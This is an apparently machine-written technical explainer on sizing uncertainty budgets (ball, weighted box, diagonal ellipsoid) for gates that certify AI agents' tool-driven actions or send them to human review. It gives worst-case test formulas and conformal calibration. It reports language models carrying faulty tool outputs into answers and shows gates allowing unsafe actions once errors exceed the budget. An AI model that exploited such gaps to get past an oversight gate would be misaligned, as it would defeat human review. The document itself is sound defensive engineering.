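# Choosing the shape of an uncertainty budget for certified decisions: ball, weighted box or diagonal ellipsoid

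## What a certified decision is and why it needs an uncertainty budget

A certified decision is an action that an automated system takes only after a test has proved the action safe for every input in a declared set around the observed input. That set, the uncertainty budget, represents the errors the input might contain, and an engineer has to fix its size and shape before the system runs. The size largely determines how many real errors fall inside the set, and the shape determines how far it extends in each direction, and so which actions the system may take without asking a person. The approach borrows from robust optimisation, a method for finding plans that hold under every value in a set, and from work on certified robustness, where researchers prove that small changes to an input cannot change a classifier's output.

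AI agents are a natural place to use certified decisions. An agent here is a language model that repeatedly calls a tool (a database, a credit bureau, a monitoring service), reads the result, and picks its next step. The result is often a record with both categorical fields, such as the name of the service that produced a number, and numerical fields, such as a risk score, an amount, or a latency. Based on that record, the agent proposes an action, for example approving a payment.

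### A correct rule and a wrong record

Suppose the policy permits the payment when the risk score is at most 0.60. The record shows 0.58, so the rule permits the payment and the agent pays. If the true score was 0.62, the payment broke the policy even though the rule is correct. Improving the rule would not help, because it receives only the recorded 0.58.

Records go wrong in ordinary ways. *PlanBench-XL* (2026), a benchmark for tool-using agents, includes deliberately faulty tools that return an outdated cached value, a value from a related but wrong database field, or a preview or estimate instead of the final figure. Each looks like a normal answer. In a real case, according to the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *Consent Order* (2025), a coding error led the credit bureau Equifax to give lenders inaccurate credit scores, affecting several hundred thousand consumers. Equifax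 settled without admitting or denying the findings.

Even a capable model may not notice that a tool's output is wrong. In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) altered the returns of three tools and counted how often 14 models carried the altered content into their final answers. When the alterations were plausible, the models did so on average 68.0% of the time for web search and 35.5% for a code executor. The code-executor tasks were arithmetic that the models mostly did correctly unaided, yet even on the problems they could solve, the wrong output replaced the right answer about a third of the time. The models were answering questions rather than approving payments, so the percentages don't transfer, but they are still a good reason to put the check somewhere other than the model.

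### The vocabulary

The examples below use the same policy (a risk score of at most 0.60) and the same budget (errors of up to 0.10 either way). The counts are invented.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Gate | The component that allows an action or sends it to human review | It sits between the agent's proposal and the payment system |
| Uncertainty budget | The declared set of errors against which a decision must stay safe | Every error from −0.10 to +0.10 in the score |
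| Certificate | A test which, when passed, proves the action safe for every error in the budget | Observed score 0.46: the worst case is 0.56, still within 0.60 |
| Margin | The distance between a condition's limit and its value at the observed record | 0.60 − 0.46 = 0.14 |
| Coverage | The probability that a real error falls inside the budget | In an audit, 950 of 1,000 scores were off by at most 0.10: about 95% |
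| Escape | A real error that falls outside the budget | The record shows 0.46, the true score is 0.58 |
| False allow | An allowed action that is unsafe for the true record | The record shows 0.46, the true score is 0.63 |
| Certified autonomy | The share of a fixed set of safe decisions that the gate allows without review | Of 200 payments known to be safe, the gate allows 120: 60% |

With several numerical fields, a condition typically limits a weighted sum of them. If x is the list of field values, w the list of weights and b the limit, the condition reads wᵀx ≤ b and the margin is b − wᵀx. (Usage varies between papers. In *CASEL* (2026), for instance, "coverage" means the share of actions that an agent executes directly, which is closer to autonomy.)

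An escape can be harmless. In the table's example, the true score of 0.58 is outside the budget, but the payment is still fine. But if the certificate is valid and the policy is right, a false allow can only happen through an escape. *SafeCommit* (Akewar and Ranjan, 2026) proves this for a closely related gate, which lists the plausible states of the world and lets an agent act only if the action is safe in all of them. Any action the gate allows is therefore safe whenever the true state is on the list. If the list contains the true state 95% of the time, unsafe actions make up at most 5% of all decisions.

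The bound limits false allows as a share of all decisions. If a gate allows only half of those decisions, a 5% bound could still let false allows make up as many as 10% of the actions it lets through. In practice, unsafe actions can also be rarer than the bound permits. In Akewar and Ranjan's simulator, a 5% target produced unsafe actions in 2.6% of episodes, because leaving out the true state does not always lead to a bad action.

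### How the CAGE gate decides

*CAGE* (Delattre, Wang and Cao, 2026) describes a gate that runs after a tool answers and before the agent acts on the answer. Its uncertainty budget allows one categorical fault, such as a stale source label or a mix-up over which set of policy rules applies. It also allows any numerical error whose Euclidean length (the square root of the sum of the squared errors in the fields) is at most a radius, which the paper sets to 0.10. The paper first rescales the fields so that one radius works for both scores and amounts.

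The gate then works as follows.

1. It lists every categorical state that one fault could have turned into the observed one, along with the observed state itself.
2. For each state it looks up the limits that the policy sets there, and tests whether every numerical error in the budget stays within them.
3. It allows the action only if every state passes.

The list is short (8 to 18 states in the main experiments), so the gate can check every state. When the policy exists as code with weighted-sum conditions, the numerical test is exact and takes one inequality per condition. The gate can also certify the verdict of a policy that exists only as a trained model, but this is a weaker guarantee because it applies to the model's verdict.

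The worked example is a credit check. The record shows a risk score of 0.46 and names the credit check as its source, for which the limit is 0.60. But the source label might be stale, and the score might have come from a sanctions screen, where the limit is 0.52. The radius is 0.10.

The payment passes if only one of the two inputs is wrong. If only the score is wrong, its worst case is 0.56, which is under the credit-check limit of 0.60. If only the label is wrong, the score of 0.46 is under the sanctions limit of 0.52. But if both are wrong, the worst-case score of 0.56 exceeds the sanctions limit of 0.52, so the gate sends the payment to a person.

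The same thing happens at any score above 0.42 and up to 0.50, where each check passes separately but the combination fails. Delattre and colleagues therefore insist on running the numerical test inside every categorical case. They also ran the problem through Marble, an open-source engine for fraud and money-laundering decisions. On 100 records of this type, the engine alone approved and stored all 100 unsafe payments. With the gate in front, it stored none of them, and the gate still let through all 100 safe payments included as controls.

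The researchers say they have not measured how often this combination arises in the field. They wrote the rule in the Marble test themselves, and when they searched published tool descriptions for limits that depend on where a record came from, they found 31 candidates and could confirm none. This matters less for the choice of shape, because shape concerns the numerical half of the budget. Any numerical limit applied to an imprecise number needs that half, whether or not labels ever go stale.

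A 32-billion-parameter language model performed poorly in place of the gate. Given the observed record, it approved 92% of the actions that were safe as observed but unsafe somewhere in the budget. With the budget and a request for the worst case added to the prompt, its approval rate swung between the two extremes across three rewordings with the same meaning.

### What a sound gate must give up

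Call a gate sound if it never allows an action that would be unsafe for some record in the budget. Delattre and colleagues prove that every sound gate must refuse whenever the observed record lies closer to the unsafe region than the budget reaches. The proof takes two lines. If an unsafe record lies within the radius, it belongs to the budget. A gate that allowed the action would then be allowing something unsafe within its own budget, which contradicts soundness. (They use "margin" for this distance to the nearest unsafe record. For a single field with weight one it equals the margin in the table above.)

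The argument holds however the gate works inside. In the credit-check example, a score of 0.45 is acceptable under both labels as it stands, but a gate with this budget must refuse it. Better engineering can bring a gate up to the ceiling, as the exact version of CAGE shows, but cannot raise it. The budget and the records' closeness to the limits set the ceiling.

A larger budget therefore lets fewer decisions through without human review. Using the income ceilings that French social-housing rules set for each zone, Delattre and colleagues report an allow rate of 0.34 at radius 0.03 and 0.22 at radius 0.10. Padding the categorical list lowers the rate even more. In another of their experiments, adding eight alternatives that served no purpose cut it from 0.172 to 0.002. At their standard settings, on a public dataset of real payment transactions, the exact gate cleared 56.8% of all decisions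 and left the rest for human review.

If the budget is even slightly smaller than the errors that can occur, some of the actions the certificate allows can be unsafe. With the certificate's radius fixed at 0.10, an adversary who could produce errors of length 0.11 made 4.6% of the allowed actions unsafe in a finance setting and 8.3% in a system-monitoring setting. When the adversary could produce errors of length 0.50, at least 98% of the allowed actions were unsafe in both settings.

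Akewar and Ranjan show the same trade-off in their simulator. An agent that acted on the single most plausible state of the world acted unsafely in 41.2% of episodes. Requiring safety in every plausible state cut that to 2.5%, but the agent then declined to act in 52.8% of episodes. Letting it make up to two low-effort checks before deciding raised task success to 97.4%, with unsafe actions at 2.6%. Those checks were always correct, which real ones won't be. Still, where a fresh reading of the record is available, it seems better to take it before arguing about the budget.

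### The same coverage in three shapes

Some error remains after the fresh readings are in, and the engineer picks a coverage, perhaps 95%. This choice leaves the trade-off open, because many different sets contain 95% of the errors.

Each past error can be plotted as a dot, with the error in the risk score on the horizontal axis and the error in the latency on the vertical axis, both after rescaling. The score is noisier, so the dots form a cloud about three times as wide as it is tall. Any of three simple outlines could enclose 95% of them.

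- **The ball** is a circle on this sheet. It has one radius for every direction, so it must be wide enough for the score errors, and it then takes in a great deal of empty paper above and below the cloud.
- **The weighted box** is a rectangle with a separate width for each field. It fits the cloud's width and height, but its corners stand for large errors in both fields at once, where there may be few dots.
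- **The diagonal ellipsoid** is an ellipse with a separate scale for each field. It follows the cloud and has no corners. "Diagonal" refers to the matrix that describes it. The ellipse itself lies flat, with its axes along the two fields.

A condition of the policy is a straight line on the same sheet, with the unsafe records on its far side. The gate centres the outline on the observed record and allows the action only if no part of the outline crosses the line. If the line runs horizontally above the cloud (a limit on latency alone), the circle reaches far up into a region where almost no errors fell, so the gate refuses actions that the other two outlines would allow. If the line is slanted, so that it limits a weighted sum of both fields, the rectangle's corner can be the first part of any outline to touch it. The circle does have an advantage along the noisy direction, where it can extend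 less far than the rectangle or the ellipse, because both of those are stretched a little further sideways to make up for being so thin.

All three shapes have the same upper limit on false allows, because each leaves out 5% of the errors. The choice of shape affects which actions go to review, and it can greatly change how many. In the one experiment where Delattre and colleagues compared the three at equal coverage, the ellipsoid allowed the most actions and the ball the fewest.

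## Computing the safety test for each shape

A budget contains infinitely many errors, so a gate can't test them one at a time. For a condition wᵀx ≤ b, it can instead compute the worst-case shift, which is the largest amount by which any error in the budget can raise wᵀx (the support function of the set at w). The condition holds for every error in the budget exactly when the margin b − wᵀx is at least as large as this shift. Bertsimas, Brown and Caramanis (2010), in *Theory and applications of Robust Optimization*, start from the same principle that a linear condition holds over a whole set if and only if its maximum over the set stays within the limit.

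The gate therefore needs a formula for that maximum. Each of the three shapes has one, short enough to work out by hand.

### Norms and dual norms

A norm is a way of measuring the length of a list of numbers. It gives every error e = (e₁, …, e_k) a number ‖e‖, subject to a few rules. Only the zero error has length zero. Multiplying an error by a number t multiplies its length by |t|. And the length of a sum of two errors is never more than the sum of their lengths. Three norms matter here:

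- the Euclidean norm, ‖e‖₂ = √(Σ eᵢ²)
- the maximum norm, ‖e‖∞, which is the largest of the |eᵢ|
- the sum norm, ‖e‖₁ = Σ |eᵢ|

The unit ball of a norm is the set of all errors whose length is at most 1. With two fields, it is a disc for the Euclidean norm and a square for the maximum norm.

Every norm on errors has a dual norm on weights, written ‖w‖*, which is the largest value of wᵀe over all errors e in the unit ball. The dual norm is therefore the worst-case shift when the budget is the unit ball. A ball of radius r scales every error by r, so the worst-case shift becomes r‖w‖*.

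The Euclidean norm is its own dual, and the maximum norm and the sum norm are duals of each other. Both facts follow from a general rule. If a norm adds up p-th powers and takes the p-th root, its dual does the same with q, where 1/p + 1/q = 1. Setting p = 2 gives q = 2, and letting p grow without limit gives q = 1. *Robust Optimal Control with Adjustable Uncertainty Sets* (Zhang, Kamgarpour and colleagues, 2016) applies this rule to budgets in control problems. The derivations below don't rely on it.

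### The largest shift for a ball, a box and an ellipsoid

Take the ball of radius ε first. The tool is the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, wᵀe ≤ ‖w‖₂‖e‖₂. To prove it for nonzero w and e, shrink or stretch both to length one and call the results ŵ and ê. The squared distance between them is 2 − 2ŵᵀê. A squared distance can't be negative, so ŵᵀê ≤ 1, and multiplying by the original lengths gives the inequality. Every error in the ball has ‖e‖₂ ≤ ε, so

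wᵀe ≤ ε‖w‖₂.

The error e = εw/‖w‖₂ has length exactly ε and raises wᵀx by exactly ε‖w‖₂, so the bound is the true maximum. This error points from the observed record towards the nearest point on the condition's line. Delattre and colleagues use this formula for the numerical half of the CAGE gate.

In a weighted box, each field's error satisfies |eᵢ| ≤ r·aᵢ, where aᵢ is the scale of the field and r is a common multiplier. A large error in one field leaves the room for error in the others unchanged, so each term of the sum can reach its own maximum. The term wᵢeᵢ is at most r·aᵢ|wᵢ|, and adding up the terms gives

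wᵀe ≤ r Σ aᵢ|wᵢ|.

The maximum occurs at a corner of the box, where every field is off by its full width, upwards if its weight is positive and downwards if the weight is negative.

The diagonal ellipsoid contains the errors with √(Σ (eᵢ/aᵢ)²) ≤ r. Write uᵢ = eᵢ/aᵢ, the error in each field counted in multiples of its scale. The list u then lies in an ordinary ball of radius r. Since eᵢ = aᵢuᵢ, the shift wᵀe equals Σ (aᵢwᵢ)uᵢ, a weighted sum of the uᵢ with weights aᵢwᵢ. The result for the ball applies directly:

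wᵀe ≤ r √(Σ aᵢ²wᵢ²).

Converting the worst u back into the original fields gives the error that reaches the maximum, eᵢ = r·aᵢ²wᵢ / √(Σ aⱼ²wⱼ²). Each field's error is proportional to the square of its scale aᵢ, so if two fields have equal weights but one is five times noisier, the worst error is 25 times larger in the noisier field.

Formulas copied from the literature may need adjusting because conventions differ. *Variable-Sized Uncertainty and Inverse Problems in Robust Optimization* (Chassein and Goerigk, 2016) gives the worst-case values for a box and a diagonal ellipsoid, but its formulas omit absolute values because the variables that take the place of the weights are always 0 or 1. A policy can have negative weights. With weights 3 and −4 and widths 0.1 and 0.02, the box formula without absolute values gives 0.22 instead of 0.38. A gate that used this formula would allow some actions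 that an error within the budget could make unsafe. The paper's ellipsoid also divides each squared error by dᵢ, which corresponds to aᵢ², so a scale of 0.1 becomes a dᵢ of 0.01.

### Why the test is exact

The test for one condition is

wᵀx + (worst-case shift) ≤ b.

Passing the test is sufficient for safety. For any error e in the budget, the true record x + e satisfies wᵀ(x + e) = wᵀx + wᵀe. This is at most wᵀx plus the worst-case shift, which the test requires to be at most b.

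Passing the test is also necessary for the condition to hold under every error in the budget. Each of the three shapes includes its boundary, so the worst error found above belongs to the budget. If the test fails, adding that error to the observed record gives a record that breaks the condition. So whenever the gate refuses an action, it can show the human reviewer a specific record, within the declared error, for which the action would be wrong.

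An affine policy usually has several conditions. To certify an action, the gate must show that every condition holds for every error in the budget. It can check each condition separately, running the test once per condition and allowing the action if all the tests pass. The argument for a single condition still applies in both directions.

The test finds the worst error separately for each condition, even though only one error actually occurs, because breaking a single condition makes the action unsafe. *A Practical Guide to Robust Optimization* (Gorissen, Yanıkoğlu and den Hertog, 2015) gives a small example. Two errors d₁ and d₂ are never negative and add up to at most 1, and the policy requires x₁ + d₁ ≤ 0 and x₂ + d₂ ≤ 0. The errors can't both equal 1, but either one can, so x₁ and x₂ must both be at most −1. The answer would be the same if the budget were the whole square in which both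 errors range from 0 to 1. When each condition limits a single field, the only part of the budget's shape that matters is how far it extends along that field.

An "at least" condition fits the same form after multiplying both sides by −1, but conditions joined by "or" do not. Suppose an action is safe if a value is at most 0.5 or at least 0.4, which covers every possible value. With an observed value of 0.45 and errors of up to 0.10, the true value could be anything from 0.35 to 0.55. Neither condition holds over that whole range, so a gate that tests them separately would refuse an action that is always safe. Such a test is cautious but not exact. The CAGE software reads the policy's source code and reports a rule as unsupported unless it consists only of weighted-sum conditions that must all hold.

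### A worked example

Suppose a policy requires 3 × (risk score) + 4 × (latency in seconds) to be at most 4. The record has a risk score of 0.55 and a latency of 0.50 seconds, so the sum is 3.65 and the margin is 0.35. The weights are w = (3, 4). For the box and the ellipsoid, r is 1, so each scale equals the half-width along its field.

| Budget | Worst error (score, latency) | Worst-case shift | Worst-case sum | Result |
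|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball, radius 0.1 | (0.060, 0.080) | 0.1 × √(3² + 4²) = 0.50 | 4.15 | Review |
| Weighted box, widths 0.1 and 0.02 | (0.100, 0.020) | 0.1 × 3 + 0.02 × 4 = 0.38 | 4.03 | Review |
| Diagonal ellipsoid, semi-axes 0.1 and 0.02 | (0.097, 0.005) | √(0.3² + 0.08²) ≈ 0.31 | 3.96 | Allow |

The ball fails because it contains latency errors of up to 0.1 seconds, and the condition weights latency heavily. Its worst error includes 0.08 seconds of latency error, four times the most that either of the other budgets contains. The box fails narrowly because the contributions of 0.30 and 0.08 add in full at its corner. In the ellipsoid, the total is the square root of the sum of their squares, so the 0.08 adds only about 0.01.

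The ellipsoid does at least as well as the ball and the box on every condition because it lies inside both, and a set can't have a larger worst-case shift than one that contains it. It lies inside the box because if √((e₁/0.1)² + (e₂/0.02)²) is at most 1, then neither |e₁|/0.1 nor |e₂|/0.02 can exceed 1. It lies inside the ball because its longest semi-axis is 0.1. This result shouldn't count in favour of ellipsoids, since it comes from leaving out errors that the other budgets cover. If real errors were spread evenly over the box, the ellipsoid would contain only about 79% of them, the ratio of the two areas (π/4).

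A fair comparison requires budgets with the same coverage. The next section covers how to resize them, which could change the result here. The ellipsoid passes only while its multiplier r is below about 1.13. The box would pass if it shrank by 8%, and the ball would pass if its radius fell to 0.07.

### An ellipsoid is a ball in other units

The derivation for the ellipsoid replaced each error eᵢ by eᵢ/aᵢ and then used the result for the ball. The same rescaling works for the whole gate. Dividing every field of the record by its scale and multiplying its weight by the same scale turns the ellipsoid into a ball of radius r, and the condition wᵀx ≤ b keeps its meaning. In the example, the weights become 0.3 and 0.08, and the vector of weights has length 0.31, the same shift as before. Zhang and colleagues likewise describe balls, ellipsoids and axis-aligned boxes as unit balls stretched by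 a matrix and moved by a vector.

Conversely, a ball in one set of units is an ellipsoid in another, so "we use a ball of radius 0.1" means little without the units. Suppose the tool in the example reports latency in milliseconds. The weight of 4 per second becomes 0.004 per millisecond, and the policy is unchanged. But a ball of radius 0.1 now contains latency errors of at most 0.1 milliseconds, and its worst-case shift falls from 0.50 to 0.30, so the same payment now passes. The box and the ellipsoid avoid this problem because their scales carry units. A scale of 0.02 seconds becomes 20 milliseconds, and the product aᵢwᵢ is 0.08 either way.

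Delattre and colleagues call their single-radius budget a "global" ball, but the error it allows in each field depends on how they rescale that field. A radius of 0.10 allows an error of up to 10 percentage points in a processor-load reading. They rescale payment amounts by logarithm, so the same radius allows a larger dollar error for a larger payment.

Engineers often rescale each field by the range of its values, but this doesn't make the errors comparable. If latency runs from 0 to 1,000 milliseconds with typical errors of 2, and a score runs from 0 to 1 with typical errors of 0.1, the rescaled errors still differ by a factor of 50. A ball matches the diagonal ellipsoid only if the rescaling divides each field by the size of its errors. Logarithms cause a different problem because they are nonlinear. A limit on a single amount can still be tested, since an amount is at most 1,000 exactly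 when its logarithm is at most log 1,000. But a condition that adds a dollar amount to other fields is no longer a weighted sum once the record contains the logarithm, so the tests above don't apply to it.

### What the tests cost

Computing wᵀx for one condition takes k multiplications, where k is the number of fields. Computing the worst-case shift takes about k more, plus one square root for the ball or the ellipsoid. For m conditions, the total is on the order of mk operations for all three shapes. If the gate must also check several categorical states, as CAGE does, it repeats the work for each one.

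In most deployments the engineer can compute each shift once and subtract it from the limit in advance, because none of the three shift formulas contains the record x. In the worked example the limit of 4 becomes 3.50 for the ball, 3.62 for the box and about 3.69 for the ellipsoid. The gate then applies the original rule with the tighter limit, which takes no extra time. The engineer needs to recompute the shifts only when the policy or the budget changes, for instance if the gate uses a wider budget for older records.

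The measured times are consistent with this, although Delattre and colleagues timed only the ball. For the simplest policies, compiled code took less than a microsecond per decision. A plain Python version took a median of 38.8 microseconds on a mixed set of 200 policies with up to 12 conditions and 8 fields. They also used this set to check the software, comparing its verdicts on 200,000 records with those of Open Policy Agent, a separate policy engine, which they ran at the worst point of each condition. The two never disagreed. Because the worst points come from the same formula as the test, this agreement mainly shows that the code implements the formula correctly, while the correctness of the formula itself depends on the proof.

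So for affine policies, computing time is no reason to prefer a ball over a box or an ellipsoid. The extra work in using a separate scale for each field is estimating the scales.

Some policies include a condition that limits a sum of squares of weighted sums, as a limit on variance does. For such conditions, the survey by Bertsimas and colleagues reports that the exact worst case can be computed efficiently over a single ellipsoid, but that the problem is NP-hard over sets with flat sides, such as boxes, meaning that no known method stays fast as the number of fields grows. With few fields, a gate can still find the exact worst case over a box by checking every corner, because the maximum of such a function always occurs at one. A box in six fields has 64 corners.

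### Where the tests come from

All three tests come from robust optimisation. Gorissen and colleagues date the first published study to Soyster in 1973. His model protects a plan against every uncertain number taking its worst value at once, which corresponds to the corner of a box. Few researchers took up the idea until the late 1990s, when Ben-Tal and Nemirovski, and separately El Ghaoui and co-workers, replaced the box with ellipsoids. According to the survey by Bertsimas and colleagues, controlling the size of such an ellipsoid amounts to setting a "budget of uncertainty", which lets the planner trade off protection and performance.

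A single theorem covers all the shapes so far. Bertsimas, Pachamanova and Sim (2004), in *Robust Linear Optimization Under General Norms*, derived the worst-case form of a linear condition when any norm at all describes the uncertainty. In the notation used here, take the budget to be all errors with ‖Me‖ ≤ r, where M is an invertible matrix. Substituting u = Me turns the budget into a plain ball of that norm, and the worst-case shift is

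r‖(Mᵀ)⁻¹w‖*.

If M is the diagonal matrix with entries 1/aᵢ, then (Mᵀ)⁻¹w has entries aᵢwᵢ. With this M, the maximum norm gives the test for the weighted box, and the Euclidean norm gives the test for the diagonal ellipsoid. If M is the identity, the Euclidean norm gives the test for the ball. A matrix with off-diagonal entries produces a tilted ellipsoid, which suits errors that tend to occur together.

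In these works on robust optimisation, the coefficients w of a condition are typically uncertain and x is the plan to choose, whereas in a gate the policy fixes w and the record x is uncertain. The same mathematics applies because swapping w and x leaves wᵀx unchanged.

### When the system chooses the action

A gate checks an action that someone else has proposed, so w, x and b are all known and taking a square root is simple arithmetic. If a system instead searches for the best action that passes the test, the shape can affect what kind of problem the computer has to solve.

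Suppose an agent divides a sum of money among several suppliers, each with an uncertain risk score sᵢ, and the policy limits the total of score times amount, Σ sᵢyᵢ ≤ b. The amounts yᵢ are now the unknowns as well as the weights in the condition. A weighted box gives a worst-case shift of r Σ aᵢyᵢ, since amounts are never negative. This shift is linear in the unknowns, so the problem remains a linear program, which has a linear goal and linear conditions. The agent plans as if each score sᵢ were higher by r·aᵢ. An ellipsoid gives a shift of r√(Σ aᵢ²yᵢ²), and the problem becomes a second-order cone program, which also allows conditions that limit the Euclidean length of a list of linear expressions.

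The shape also affects which plan comes out best because an ellipsoid, unlike a box, gives the agent a reason to spread its money. Suppose the agent divides one unit of money between two suppliers with the same scale a. Under the box, the worst-case shift is r·a for every split. Under the ellipsoid, it is r·a if everything goes to one supplier but about 0.71r·a for an even split, because the ellipsoid excludes the case where both scores are at their worst together.

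Cone programs are harder to solve than linear programs, but not by enough to rule out ellipsoids. In an example with ten risky assets, Bertsimas, Brown and Caramanis solved 600 robust portfolio problems, 200 of them with ellipsoids, in a bit under ten minutes on a laptop of the time. Eight problems that used the full probability distribution took about 5.2 hours. The difference between cone and linear programs matters more for yes-or-no choices, such as which links to include in a route. Chassein and Goerigk show that a box of fixed size only increases the length of each link, so an ordinary shortest-path algorithm still finds the best route. That algorithm can't be applied directly to an ellipsoid, because the square root in the ellipsoid's formula doesn't split into a separate length for each link.

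None of this applies if the agent's choice never multiplies an uncertain number. For example, suppose the policy limits 3 × (risk score) plus the amount paid, and only the score is uncertain. The worst-case shift is then the same for every amount, so the agent can subtract it from the limit and solve a linear program under any of the three shapes.

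## Calibrating the three shapes to the same coverage

The test for the ball needs a radius, and the tests for the box and the ellipsoid need a scale for each field and a common multiplier r. These numbers have to come from data. An engineer can size all three shapes to the same coverage with split conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses past errors to build a set with a guaranteed average coverage, whatever distribution the errors follow.

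### The procedure

1. Collect past errors. For each of many records, find the true values and subtract the observed ones, which gives an error e = (e₁, …, e_k). Split the errors at random into three parts.
2. Use the first part to estimate a scale aᵢ for each field, such as the standard deviation of its errors. The ball has no scales and skips this step.
3. Compute a score for each error in the second part, using the formula for the shape.
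4. Sort the scores and take one near the 95% point as the radius.
5. Use the third part to check what share of errors falls inside the budget.

The scores are:

- for the ball, ‖e‖₂ = √(Σ eᵢ²)
- for the weighted box, the largest of the |eᵢ|/aᵢ
- for the diagonal ellipsoid, √(Σ (eᵢ/aᵢ)²)

An error's score is the smallest radius at which the budget contains it. An error with a ball score of 0.06 lies inside every ball of radius 0.06 or more. So a radius at least as large as 95% of the scores gives a budget that contains 95% of the errors in the second part. The score alone determines the budget's shape, because the budget consists of all errors that score at or below the radius. *A Kernel Nonconformity Score for Multivariate Conformal Prediction* (2026) makes this point for conformal methods in general. According to *Minimum Volume Conformal Sets for Multivariate Regression* (2025), the standard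 score for several numbers at once is a norm of the error, typically the Euclidean norm, which gives the ball here.

Hong, Huang and Lam (2017), in *Learning-based Robust Optimization*, split the data in the same way for robust optimisation, using one part to choose the shape and another to set the size. Their ellipsoid can use the full covariance matrix of the errors, only its diagonal (the diagonal ellipsoid), or the identity matrix (the ball). They also centre the set on the average error instead of zero, which helps when errors are biased in one direction, for example when a cached total always lags behind the true one. If μ is the average error, the engineer subtracts μ from each error before scoring it and adds wᵀμ to the worst-case shift.

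Collecting the errors is usually the hardest step because it requires the true values. An engineer can get these by querying the original source, waiting for a figure to settle, or auditing a sample by hand. Delattre and colleagues instead produced errors deliberately by injecting faults into the software that assembles tool results, 4,000 times for each kind of fault. After validation checks, the 95th percentile of the error's length was between 0.079 and 0.095 for the faults their budget was supposed to cover, and they use this to justify a radius of 0.10. Their method avoids audits, but the justification depends on whether the injected faults resemble the ones that occur in use.

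### The guarantee

Suppose the second part contains n errors and the engineer accepts an escape rate of α, which is 5% for 95% coverage. The radius is the ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉-th smallest score, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. Angelopoulos and Bates explain in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) that a new error then falls inside the budget with probability at least 1 − α. If no two scores tie, the probability is also at most 1 − α + 1/(n + 1).

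The guarantee assumes that the n past errors and the new one are exchangeable, meaning that every order of the n + 1 errors is equally likely. Independent errors from one unchanging process are exchangeable. The assumption fails if, for example, 200 past errors all come from a single outage and the next error comes from an ordinary day.

The proof uses exchangeability, which makes the new score equally likely to take any rank from 1 to n + 1 among all the scores. If the budget's radius is the m-th smallest past score, the new error falls inside the budget exactly when the new score's rank is at most m, which has probability m/(n + 1). The rule picks the smallest m that makes this probability at least 1 − α.

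With n = 200 errors and 95% coverage, (n + 1)(1 − α) is 190.95, which rounds up to 191, so the radius is the 191st smallest score. A finite radius with the 95% guarantee requires at least 19 errors. With 19, the radius is the largest score. With 18, it would have to be the 19th smallest score, which doesn't exist.

Rounding up can raise average coverage noticeably above the 95% target in small samples. With 38 errors, the rule uses the largest score, and average coverage is 38/39, or 97.4%. With 39 errors, average coverage is exactly 95%. *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* (2025) gives the general formula for this excess. The simplest way to compare shapes is to use the same number of errors for each, so that the excess is the same.

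The proof does not depend on the number of fields or the formula for the score. All three shapes therefore have the same guarantee, and a record with 20 fields needs no more calibration errors than a record with two.

### How much realized coverage varies

The 95% is an average over all the samples the engineer might have drawn. A particular sample of 200 may contain too few large errors, making the radius too small. *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (2026) describes the guarantee as controlling only the mean of the realized coverage, while the lower tail of the coverage distribution shows how often a sample gives too small a radius.

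Vladimir Vovk showed that if the radius is the m-th smallest of n scores, the realized coverage follows a Beta(m, n − m + 1) distribution, the same as the m-th smallest of n numbers drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 1. For n = 200 this is Beta(191, 10), which has a mean of 95.0% and a standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) gives the variance as about α(1 − α)/(n + 2), so the standard deviation shrinks roughly as 1/√n and is 0.5 points at n = 2,000.

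A sample of 200 produces a budget with less than 95% coverage about 45% of the time, though usually not much less. Very small samples are riskier. With the minimum of 19 errors, coverage falls below 90% about 14% of the time (0.9¹⁹).

An engineer who wants more assurance can use a higher score as the radius. Hong and colleagues choose the score's rank so that realized coverage reaches the target with a stated confidence. Reaching 95% coverage with 95% confidence takes at least 59 errors. With 200 errors, they use the 196th smallest score instead of the 191st, which raises average coverage to 97.5% and sends more actions to review. The minimum of 59 doesn't depend on the size of the problem. But scenario generation, which requires a plan to be safe in every sampled case, needs 336 samples for the same assurance when the plan has 11 variables, and 2,331 when it has 100.

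This variation limits how closely an engineer can match the coverage of two shapes. If each shape is calibrated on its own sample of 200 errors, the difference between their realized coverages has a standard deviation of about 2.2 points. Errors that score high under one shape tend to score high under the other, so calibrating both on the same sample reduces the mismatch but does not eliminate it.

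The check in step 5 also adds noise. If a budget truly covers 95% of errors, its coverage measured on 200 fresh errors varies by another 1.5 points. So a measured coverage of 93% is unremarkable when the calibration and the check each use 200 errors. *Conformal prediction for full and sparse polynomial chaos expansions* (2026) treats the noise from the check as negligible only with about a million fresh cases or more. To test the software for bugs, Angelopoulos and Bates recommend storing the scores, repeatedly splitting them at random into calibration and checking sets, and averaging the measured coverage. An average far from 95% suggests a bug.

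The third part must not influence the radius. If the engineer sees 93% coverage and enlarges the budget until coverage reaches 95%, the third part has become calibration data, and checking the coverage again requires new errors.

Fresh errors can also help judge a budget fixed in advance. *When Robustness Meets Conservativeness* (Zhou and Zhu, 2025) estimates the budget's escape rate as n/(n + 1) times the observed rate, plus 1/(n + 1). With 9 escapes among 200 errors, this gives 10/201, or just under 5%. On average, the estimate is at least as high as the true escape rate, but a sample with unusually few escapes can make it too low.

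Using Marble, the fraud-decision engine, Delattre and colleagues calibrated a radius on one half of their errors and tested it on the other. They set the radius to the 95th percentile of the first half, 0.052. In the second half, for the kinds of fault the budget was meant to cover, only 0.6% of errors both fell outside the radius and changed the engine's decision. This figure excludes errors that fell outside the radius without changing the decision, so it can't be compared directly with the nominal 5%.

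### Six fields as a running example

Delattre and colleagues report that the 95th percentile of the absolute error was 0.055 in one real field and 0.019 in another, a ratio of 2.9. The sizes below assume a record with six fields, three as noisy as the first and three as quiet as the second, with independent Gaussian errors centred on zero.

A Gaussian error stays within 1.96 standard deviations 95% of the time, so dividing each field's 95% error bound by 1.96 gives its standard deviation, which is 0.0281 for each noisy field and 0.0097 for each quiet one. The scales aᵢ are these standard deviations.

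For the box, all six errors must stay within their widths at once. Since the fields are independent, the joint coverage is the per-field coverage raised to the sixth power. Each field therefore needs coverage of 0.95^(1/6), or 99.15%, which a Gaussian reaches at 2.63 standard deviations.

For the ellipsoid, the squared score is a sum of six squared standard Gaussian variables, so it follows a chi-squared distribution with six degrees of freedom. The 95% point of this distribution is 12.59, and the radius is the square root of that, 3.55.

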